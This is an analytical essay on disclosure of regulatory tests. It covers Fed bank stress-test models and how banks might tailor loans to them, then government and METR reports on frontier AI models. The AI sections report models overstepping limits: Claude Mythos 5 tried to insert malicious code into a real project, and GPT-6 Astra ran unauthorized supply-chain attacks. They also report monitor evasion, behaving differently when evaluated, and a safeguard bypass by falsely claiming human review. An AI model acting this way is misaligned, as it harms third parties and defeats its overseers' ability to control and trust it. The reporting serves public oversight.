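The example also assumes that a weak bank cannot get money elsewhere. Suppose instead that the government promises to raise any bank with a value below 1 up to 1. If the regulator publishes every bank's value, the government has to add 0.5 to each of the four weak banks, and all ten survive, compared with only six under full disclosure without the promise.

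But the promise costs the government most under full disclosure, which requires 2.0 of public money. With the vague "pass", only the two weak banks that did not pass need help, at a cost of 1.0. If the regulator publishes nothing, the government can save all ten banks by adding 0.08 to each, for a total of 0.8. The last two options cost less because the good banks' surplus covers part of the gap. Full disclosure with a backstop makes the weak banks stronger, while the other options leave some banks with far less than they need. Those banks will be in trouble again if investors ever find out which they are.

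The promise may also cost much less than these figures suggest. The example assumes a bank's value is fixed, but in a panic a bank is worth less partly because people fear it will fail or the government will seize it. A credible promise reduces that fear, and private investors may then provide the capital themselves. This is close to what happened in 2009, when nine of the ten banks with shortfalls covered them without the Treasury's new offer, though many of them already had public money from earlier programs.

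It probably mattered that the Treasury set out its terms for providing capital in February, before the Fed named the banks in May. A bank with a shortfall already had a way to fill it when investors saw the figure. Europe had no common fund for this in 2011, so each government had to rescue its own banks. A government that cannot afford to rescue a weak bank has a reason to prefer a lenient test, and investors who know this have less reason to believe the results.

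## Publishing the stress-test models and scenarios

The Fed writes the scenario and the models that produce each bank's stress-test result. For most of the test's history it kept much of this material from the banks, and in 2024 their trade groups sued to have it disclosed. Drug companies and Boeing had wanted regulators to keep records closed, but the banks stood to gain from disclosure because they could use the models and scenarios to work out what would lower their capital requirements. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 on September 30, 2026, to seek public comment on models and scenarios every year.

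### What the Fed used to keep back

The scenario sets a path for 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, and the models estimate what each bank would lose if the economy followed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model for credit cards puts the share of loans lost at 2% plus twice the rise in the unemployment rate. Unemployment rises by about 5.5 points in the 2026 scenario, so this model would predict losses of 13%. The 2% and the multiplier of two are the model's coefficients, and a bank needs to know them, not just that unemployment matters, to calculate its own losses.

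In 2019 the Fed began to describe the general structure of its models and list their key variables, but it did not publish the full equations. According to a staff memo to the Fed's board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), banks needed more detail to judge how a change in their business would affect their capital requirement.

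Banks could not adjust their balance sheets to suit the scenario, because the Fed announced it by February 15 but tested each balance sheet as it stood on the previous December 31. If the hypothetical recession included a crash in commercial property, a bank learned this too late to improve its result by selling its property loans.

The Fed held back the equations for two reasons. A bank that knew them could choose assets that did well in the model, whether or not they were safe. Banks might also all adopt the Fed's view of risk, which the staff memo calls a "model monoculture". The largest banks must run their own stress tests, and a bank that copies the Fed's model is unlikely to find a danger that the Fed has missed.

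Secrecy gave only partial protection, because the Fed publishes loss rates for each bank and type of loan. A bank that compared several years of these figures could reasonably guess which loans the models treated leniently.

### The banks' lawsuit

On December 23, 2024, the Fed said it would propose publishing the models and taking comments on both the models and the scenarios. It cited recent changes in administrative law, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. The Fed probably meant the Supreme Court's decision that June to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

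Five business groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Fed the next day in a federal court in Ohio. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) reported that the groups wanted to force the Fed to open the tests' design to public comment and did not want to abolish the tests.

The groups relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Covington later invoked against the FDA's release of rejection letters. The Act normally requires an agency to publish a draft of a binding rule and consider comments before adopting it. The Fed had published the formula for the stress capital buffer, which binds every large bank, but the formula's most important number comes from the models. If the Fed raised the multiplier in the credit card example from two to three, predicted losses would rise from 13% to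 18.5%. Card lenders could then need more capital even though the regulation's text had not changed. The groups complained that the Fed's models were "adopted in secret" and led to unexplained swings in requirements, according to Banking Dive.

The Fed could have answered that a model is only a tool for applying a published rule to a particular bank, much as an examiner applies judgment to a loan file. But the banks seem to have the better argument, because the Fed used the same models for all of them. The "secret law" ruling in the 737 MAX case would not have helped the Fed, because it depended on Boeing's methods applying to only one aircraft.

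No court is likely to settle the question in this case. American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit* reports that the groups first asked for a ruling by October 31, 2025. In May 2025 they and the Fed jointly asked the court to pause the case. The plaintiffs said the Fed was making a good-faith effort to bring its tests into line with the law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed, plaintiffs seek pause in stress test lawsuit* (2025). The judge granted the pause and later extended it. On December 5, 2026, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) that the groups had decided to withdraw the suit because the Fed had become much more transparent.

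Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes but regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

### The new disclosure process

The Fed issued its proposal on October 24, 2025. The final rules are largely the same, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on another Chinese financial site. The proposal set out this process:

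| What the Fed publishes | When | Public comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model documentation | Every year | On material changes |
| Material changes to models | Before using them in a test | Yes |
| Other changes to models | With the yearly documentation | Not required |
| Draft scenario | Around October 15 | At least 30 days |
| Final scenario | By February 15 | Already taken |

The documentation includes each model's equations, variables and coefficients. It also covers the model's assumptions and limitations, the reasons for the Fed's choices and the alternatives it considered.

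Under the proposal, a change is material if it could move any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the ratios of all the tested banks by an average of at least 0.1 points. The average ignores whether a ratio rises or falls, so opposite movements do not cancel out. The Fed estimates these effects with the previous year's scenario and data. Only a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one counts as a model change, so the Fed could apparently re-estimate an old equation with newer data without asking for comments.

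The proposal moved the date of the balance sheet from December 31 to September 30, so a bank that reads the draft scenario in mid-October can't change the loans the Fed will test. Trading positions are a possible exception because the Fed dates them separately. Under the rules in force at the time of the proposal, the Fed could choose any date from October 1 to March 1, so a bank might see the draft market shock while it could still rearrange its trades. The final rules make this harder to exploit because banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss.

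Future scenarios will also be easier to predict. The Fed had already published guides for setting unemployment and house prices, and it proposed adding seven more, for variables such as share prices and commercial property prices. A bank could use these to roughly estimate the hypothetical recession in next year's test, well before the date on which the Fed measures its balance sheet.

The detailed loan data that banks submit stay confidential, so an outside economist can check whether an equation makes sense but can't rerun the test for JPMorgan Chase. The Fed proposed giving each bank more information about its own result, but would send this directly to the bank.

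The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) also asked whether the Fed should go further and write the models into its regulations. This would give banks the most certainty, but it would make the models much harder to update. In the 2000s, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac put its stress-test model in a regulation and left the model's parameters unchanged for as long as the rule was in force. The model badly underestimated mortgage losses in the housing bust, and the government had to take control of both companies in 2008.

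### The 2026 test and the frozen buffers

The Fed began taking comments before it had finished the new rules. It published a draft of the 2026 scenario in October 2025, along with the documentation for its models. Moving the balance-sheet date to September was still a proposal, so banks saw the draft about ten weeks before the usual date of December 31. The final scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) released on February 4, was substantially similar to the draft.

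According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one Fed governor acknowledged that early publication could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but thought the Fed's vote to freeze the buffers until 2027 reduced the risk. Under the freeze, a good result in 2026 would not lower any bank's requirement. But the vote came five weeks after the snapshot, so banks may not have known about the freeze when they could still adjust.

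Bowman justified the freeze by saying that the Fed should correct any faults commenters found in the models before using them to set new requirements. Michael Barr, her predecessor as vice chair and still a governor, dissented. He wrote in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that he had opposed taking comments on the models because it would make the tests "stagnate", and that the freeze showed this was already happening.

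The 2026 results give his objection some support, since the freeze kept the buffer of First Citizens, the weakest performer, from rising. But it also kept the buffers of 16 other banks from falling, so it did not simply favor the industry. The freeze may also have been a one-time drawback of starting the process. Whenever commenters find a serious fault close to a test, the Fed will again have to choose between using a model it knows is flawed and delaying.

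Barr also dissented from the scenario decision, because the Fed had made several model changes that reduced the test's severity without making others to keep it realistic. In June, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' total capital had fallen by less than in any test since 2020. This is consistent with Barr's objection, but healthier banks or a milder scenario could also explain it.

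### How a bank could tailor its loans to the model

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans in two categories, A and B. In a severe recession, it would lose 8% of the loans in each category, but the Fed's model predicts losses of 8% for A and 4% for B. Once the Fed publishes the model, the bank moves $30 billion from A to B. For simplicity, assume that risk-weighted assets stay at $100 billion, that the bank earns $2 billion during the recession to offset losses, and that it plans no dividends.

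| $ billion | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category A loans | 60 | 30 |
| Category B loans | 40 | 70 |
| Loss in the Fed's model | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Loss in a real recession | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Capital the bank must hold | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Capital left after a real recession | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The required capital is the ordinary 4.5% minimum plus the fall in capital that the model predicts. Moving the loans reduces the requirement by $1.2 billion but leaves the bank just as risky. If the bank pays that money out to shareholders, it enters the recession with less capital to absorb losses. The result would be worse if category B were actually the riskier category, which is quite possible because riskier loans usually pay more interest.

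The problem is manageable if only one bank does this. But every tested bank can read the same equation, and if most of them move into category B, the Fed's mistake about one kind of loan weakens the whole banking system.

How quickly the Fed can correct the mistake depends on its cause. If the 4% comes from old data, the Fed can probably re-estimate the equation without waiting for comments. If the equation leaves out something important about category B, the Fed needs to make a conceptual change, and it would have to publish that change and consider comments first. This is because correcting the loss rate would lower this bank's projected capital ratio after the move by 2.8 points, 14 times the threshold for a material change. The staff acknowledge in their memo that publication could delay changes while risks build up in areas that the test treats leniently.

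### Planning and gaming

The staff expected publication to improve the models through outside criticism and to increase confidence that the test is fair. They also thought investors could better assess a bank's risks and banks could plan their capital with fewer surprises.

The same knowledge that helps banks plan also lets them tailor their holdings to the model. If category B really were half as risky as category A, a bank that moved into it would be responding to the capital rules as the Fed intended. The move is harmful only because the model is wrong. A supporter of publication can therefore argue that the best protection against tailoring is to let outsiders find the model's errors.

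A bank has good reason to tell the Fed when a model overstates its losses, but no reason to report when the model understates them. Academics and advocacy groups might report those errors, but they have less money at stake and can't see the loan data. Over several rounds of comments, the Fed could correct most of the errors that cost banks money and few of those that save them money. When Barr cast the only vote against the proposal in October 2025, he predicted "overly optimistic projections", partly because of less conservative modeling and partly because of "gaming by banks", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

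The Fed expects the changes to have no material effect on total capital requirements. But such estimates normally apply the new models to the loans banks already hold, so they would not account for banks later tailoring their lending to the models.

*Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September 2026 that two provisions of the final framework had come from public comments. When the Fed adopted the rules, it opened a 60-day comment period on improving its model of noninterest income, such as fees. The trade groups have already suggested how the model could better reflect income from card rewards, investment banking and wealth management. They may well be right, since banks know these businesses better than the Fed does, but a more favorable model would also save some banks money.

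One answer to the worry about gaming is that examiners will monitor changes in banks' portfolios (Hintze 2026). Examiners should notice a shift as large as the one in the example, but they would find it harder to prove that the bank made the shift because of the model, since the bank could usually point to an ordinary business reason. The public also could not tell whether examiners had objected, because their criticisms are confidential supervisory information.

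### Evidence that banks adapt

No study seems to have shown that banks changed their portfolios after the Fed published its models. It is too early to expect one, because the full documentation has been public only since October 2025 and the first buffers that could reflect it are due in 2027.

The older evidence is of limited help. Flannery and colleagues saw no significant shift between types of loans, but the equations were secret in the years they studied. A bank that had the equations would probably look first for changes within each type, which their data did not capture. For example, it might keep the same amount of commercial property loans but choose ones with features that lead the model to project smaller losses.

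The case for secrecy therefore depends mostly on incentives, as did the FAA's prediction about bird-strike reports, which did not come true. The incentive is considerably stronger here, because a large bank can free billions of dollars of capital, while airports risked some reputation. Researchers with access to the Fed's confidential loan data could test the idea by checking whether banks moved toward loans with low published loss rates after October 2025, and whether those loans later did worse than the model predicted.

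### Averaging and a test without binding results

The second rule the Fed adopted in September addresses the banks' complaint about volatility. If a bank is tested in consecutive years, the Fed will base its buffer on the average of the bank's last two results. The averaging will start in 2028, so that both results come from models the public has had a chance to comment on. The Fed expects the changes to cut by about half how much requirements move from year to year.

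Averaging also makes a bank's buffer slower to reflect new risks. If the bank's predicted fall in capital rises from 3 percentage points to 5, its buffer at first reflects only 4. Barr raised this objection in September 2025, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). Slower changes probably help a bank plan its lending, but they are a disadvantage if its risks really have grown that fast.

Barr has proposed making the tests nonbinding and raising the minimum capital requirements instead, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, likewise wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital and to use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

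This would remove much of the conflict. If a test does not set a requirement, banks have a weaker legal claim to comment on it and less to gain from preparing for it, so the Fed could change the models and scenarios each year without warning. But a higher minimum would apply to careful and reckless banks alike, unless the Fed found another way to tell them apart. Banks would still care about the test as long as the Fed published their results, because a bad result could alarm investors even if it had no legal effect.

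## What governments have published about frontier AI tests

Barr wants bank stress tests to stop setting capital requirements. Government tests of AI models already have no binding effect of that kind, because neither CAISI nor its British counterpart, UK AISI, can approve or reject a model. UK AISI often publishes its findings even when they are awkward for companies that cooperate with it. CAISI has published far less about the companies it works with.

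### CAISI's evaluations and its public reports

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not list them. At least three reports on named models were public by then. Two date from late 2024, when CAISI tested models jointly with UK AISI. Both are on AISI's blog, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 19, 2024) and one on OpenAI's o1 (December 18, 2024). The institutes tested both models before release, but the reports came out about four weeks and two weeks after release, respectively. The third report is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

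CAISI may have published a few other reports, but even if it has published nine, more than 30 evaluations would have no public report. The number could be higher, because NIST's wording suggests that its total includes only work done under agreements with developers. DeepSeek has no such agreement, so reports on its models would not count toward that total. But NIST did not define an evaluation. If CAISI counts three rounds of tests on one model as three evaluations, a single report could cover all three, and fewer reports would be missing.

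In September 2025 the two institutes also described their work with OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of the companies' models. CAISI's testers had found, for example, that someone could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming a human review had taken place. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The FAA similarly announces a fault and its remedy together in an airworthiness directive. Publishing this way is safe, but readers learn only about weaknesses the developer has fixed.

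These are the main public reports in which either institute assessed particular models:

| Published | Tester | Models | Agreement with the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Yes |
| December 2024 | Both | o1 | Yes |
| 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek models | No |
| November 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Yes |
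| April 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | None known |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | None known |
| September 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| December 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |

On this evidence, CAISI's publications since 2025 have mainly been about companies that have no agreement with it, but UK AISI's have not.

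CAISI's pattern could have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and test the models. CAISI needs no permission to test them and receives nothing in confidence, so there is little for Exemption 4 or the Trade Secrets Act to protect.

A less innocent explanation is that the results suit American policy. NIST says one purpose of the testing agreements is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber ability. Both explanations are probably partly right. An American company choosing a model can learn more from its government about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about those of the American models it is more likely to buy.

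The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on UK AISI's website in July 2026, about a month after the first reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. It is unclear whether officials made an exception or whether the assessment came out because the British partner published it.

### What the testing agreements provide

NIST's announcement of the agreements does not specify who may publish a finding or whether a developer can review a report first. The text of the agreements does not appear to be public.

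MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the original terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, so they may no longer apply. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI promised secrecy or publication, or left the question open, and the answer could decide an Exemption 4 claim.

UK AISI has also announced partnerships, including with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. It is similarly unclear how far a developer can review, change or delay UK AISI's reports.

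The questions that distinguish the older regimes from one another have these answers for AI tests in late 2026:

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What record exists? | Results of more than 40 evaluations, in an unknown form | Internal results, public summaries and some full papers |
| Who decides on release? | The executive branch, which reportedly stopped publication in 2026 | Apparently UK AISI, subject to any terms it has agreed |
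| When does it come out? | Two to four weeks after release in 2024; since then, mostly never | From a few weeks to about three months after release in the GPT-6 Astra reports |
| What does the tester remove? | Unknown | Apparently weaknesses that a developer has yet to fix |
| How can the company object? | Federal notice rules, any review rights in its agreement, or refusing further tests | Any review rights in its agreement, or refusing further tests |

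### What UK AISI publishes and withholds

UK AISI does not publish a separate report on every model either. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report, but its reports on named models had covered far fewer. The trends report pools two years of results, which helps legislators see how fast the technology is changing. But a customer cannot use a trend to decide whether to trust one product, just as lenders in 2009 could not have used a single loss total for 19 banks to judge any one of them.

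Governments publish some results late and in passing. In a July 2026 comparison, AISI mentioned internal evaluations from 2025 in which models with public weights lagged the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. It disclosed the older figure because the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months.

When the trends report appeared, the UK government (2025) noted that UK AISI also helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. Publishing a weakness before it is fixed would help attackers. Software researchers have long avoided this by telling the manufacturer privately and publishing after the repair. In September 2025, UK AISI examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards.

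UK AISI gives specific results when it writes about a named model. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps per attempt. AISI also shows how the results changed with the amount of computing each model could use. In its report on GPT-5.5, it acknowledged that it had been unable to verify OpenAI's final safeguards, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted. Without such admissions, readers could mistake a test of an earlier version for a test of the product on sale.

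### The Zero Energy results

UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can see how far an attacker gets. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). The network had strong security controls, and nobody deliberately planted a way in.

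| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Its quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row is an impressive result from a small sample. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. The count of 11 successes for GPT-6 Astra also excludes runs that did not finish. The main result holds despite both limitations, because the previous model never succeeded.

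The test conditions matter more. UK AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the model can do if someone gets around its protections, but not how hard that is. The simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sensibly concluded that the result marks a big jump in ability but does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Thesis9 could make that judgment because UK AISI had disclosed the conditions, including its own mistake. Besides its summary, the institute has published a full paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

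The report was late for one of the two successful models, GPT-6 Astra, which customers had been using for 89 days since OpenAI released it on September 3. The other, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come out only in November. The NCSC responded to the findings by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice would have been useful to them in September, although the institute may not have had the results by then.

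### GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's system card

A developer that summarizes a government test in its system card chooses what to include and how to describe it. The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on OpenAI's own assessments and mentions no government test.

OpenAI and UK AISI broadly agree on the model's cyber ability. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Under that framework, a Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had warned before release that it could not rule out this rating. The Zero Energy report added evidence for the rating from outside the company, along with a cost and a comparison with the previous model, but it did not expose anything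 OpenAI had hidden.

The system card covers much that the Zero Energy report leaves out, particularly the safeguards. OpenAI describes its monitoring of the model and its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also discloses the unflattering result that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to. Readers need both documents to learn how dangerous the model could be and how well OpenAI has contained it.

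The two organizations differ more on whether the model stays within its instructions. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But on September 28, 25 days after the release, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

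Both results can be true, because a model may behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse on a hacking task where tampering would help it succeed. But someone who read only the system card would expect a general improvement and miss a serious exception. OpenAI had added a caution on September 9 that an absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in every setting. The card's change log lists another update on September 29, the day after UK AISI's report, but that update added an appendix about a different product.

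Before the FDA decided on camizestrant, its staff could put their objections next to AstraZeneca's claims in a single document. For GPT-6 Astra, readers had to find the government's objection on a separate website from the developer's claims, after the model was on sale.

### The Mythos 5 incident

UK AISI and Anthropic came closer to the FDA's approach after a test went wrong. On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It found that AI agents under test had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and the institute published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week later. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to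 get malicious code into a real open-source project.

The institute had reason not to disclose this, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It no longer gives agents this access as standard practice.

The UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models realized they were being evaluated. The difference is important because a model that behaves well only when it suspects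 a test may not do so in ordinary use. If only Anthropic had published, readers might not have known about the disagreement.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, faces the same problem as a government tester because it sees material that a developer wants to keep private. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a full risk report for internal use and a redacted version for the public, *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026). METR read the private version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

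Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They had much less faith in the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version and that readers therefore cannot check.

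METR's review still deserves some weight because Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, yet let METR publish a criticism that the public evidence alone would not have supported. A company would be unlikely to approve one if it could easily show the criticism was wrong. The favorable part of the review is harder to weigh because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's private report. They could test the report's reasoning but might not have noticed if it left something out.

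A veto does the most damage to the overall record. In an invented example, METR reviews ten risk reports and finds five adequate and five poor, and the companies veto three of the unfavorable reviews. The public then sees five favorable reviews out of seven, or 71%, when the true figure is 50%, even if every published review is honest. A reviewer might also soften a criticism to avoid a veto, and no one outside could detect this.

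METR handles part of this problem by stating what the company changed. The October review says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions stayed the same during the company's review, apart from minor edits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Such a statement reveals almost nothing that a company would want to keep secret. A government tester could include one in every report, so that readers would at least know whether they were missing something important.

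METR has since obtained better terms. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic in October gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and could not veto the publication of their analysis. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but the terms of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

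That review shows how a redacted report can be accurate and still mislead. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Many drug companies' press releases about FDA rejections had the same fault. Lurie and METR could show this only because they had the rejection letters and the private report, respectively.

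### Reasons for withholding findings

Anthropic wrote to a British parliamentary committee on December 4, 2026, to defend its redactions to METR's report on how far AI was accelerating the company's research. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had asked for the unredacted version. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Drug companies make the same argument about competitors, but Anthropic's version also has a public interest in its favor. Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, and publishing techniques that speed up research would work against that. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

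Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He conceded that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. His reply is good because the only harm Anthropic describes in its letter is the harm from competitors seeing the information. The obvious worry would be a leak, which White did not raise.

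Security is a stronger reason to withhold some findings, since attackers could follow a description of how a model broke into a network. But this justifies withholding the method more than the outcome. A company could use the number of successful runs, their duration and their cost to judge how seriously to take its defenses, and nobody could use those figures to attack it. Criminals might use them to choose which model to steal or jailbreak, although OpenAI had already announced that GPT-6 Astra was its most dangerous model in this respect.

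Keeping test results secret can also create false confidence. SecureWorld warned that a review that leads to approval without producing findings anyone can act on "just creates the appearance of oversight". CAISI does not approve models, but customers may not know this. When a developer mentions that the government tested its model, it can sound like an endorsement, and customers have no report to check it against.

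The remaining argument against publication is that developers cooperate voluntarily, so a tester that embarrasses them may lose access to their next model. The FAA similarly predicted that airports would stop reporting bird strikes. UK AISI's experience so far gives the argument little support. The institute publicized Mythos 5's behavior in August, and in December White wrote that Anthropic greatly valued its work with the institute and looked forward to continuing it. UK AISI also criticized GPT-6 Astra in September, and its December report covers a newer OpenAI model with the cyber safeguards disabled. The institute could hardly have arranged that without OpenAI's help.

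This evidence covers two companies over a few months. Both were under public scrutiny after their models had broken into outside systems that summer, so refusing a government tester would have looked especially bad. UK AISI may also have kept its access partly by holding back findings that would have annoyed the companies more than what it published. The clearest recent threat to that access was the Trump administration's request to American developers, which has since been reversed. There is no sign that anything the institute had published prompted the request.

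## Applying each disclosure rule to an AI test finding

Suppose a developer lends a government tester its new model for two weeks. With the developer's safeguards off, the model takes over a simulated company network in nine of ten attempts. The network has strong defenses, and the developer's previous model never got past them. The tester reports this to the developer on day 14. The developer strengthens its safeguards and releases the model on day 24, before the tester has tried the new version. (The case is invented, though it resembles UK AISI's Zero Energy test.)

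A hospital's security manager can use the finding as a warning that attacks may soon get cheaper if criminals can steal the model or get around its safeguards. But a customer who wants to know how well those safeguards work will learn almost nothing from it, because they were off during the test and the developer has since changed them.

The older regimes supply six rules that a government could apply to this finding:

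| Rule | What the public learns | When | What the publisher removes | Who can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company summary only (FDA before 2025) | Whatever the developer puts in its system card | Day 24, if at all | Anything the developer would rather omit | Nobody outside the company |
| Prompt redacted letter (FDA since 2025) | The tester's finding and reasons | Day 15, or day 24 if tied to release | Attack methods and details of safeguards | The developer, if it gets notice |
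| Briefing before the decision (FDA advisory committees) | The finding next to the developer's reply | About day 22 | The same, plus raw test logs | The developer, over redactions; the public, at a meeting |
| Public standard and verdict (aircraft certification) | The requirement, and that the model met it | Standard months earlier, verdict on day 24 | All the evidence, including the finding | Anyone, over the standard; the developer, over the evidence |
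| Standard score (bank stress tests) | "Nine of ten", next to rivals' scores | On a fixed schedule | Test logs and the network's design | Developers, over the design of the test |
| Published test method (stress-test models since 2025) | How the tester builds and scores its tests | Before testing | Possibly the exact network | Anyone, in a comment period |

### Rules from drug regulation

If the developer is the only one to publish, it can truthfully write that government experts tested the model and that their feedback improved its safeguards. Readers of that statement would not learn that the model took over the network, or that nobody outside the company had checked the improvement. Drug companies left out comparable facts, including patients' deaths, when the FDA kept its rejection letters secret.

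An AI developer might be franker, as OpenAI was when it gave GPT-6 Astra the highest danger rating on its own scale. But it would also choose when to be frank. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website, but "kept it under wraps". *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. This criticism overlooks UK AISI's reports, but it fairly describes what the public can read about a model that CAISI alone has tested this year.

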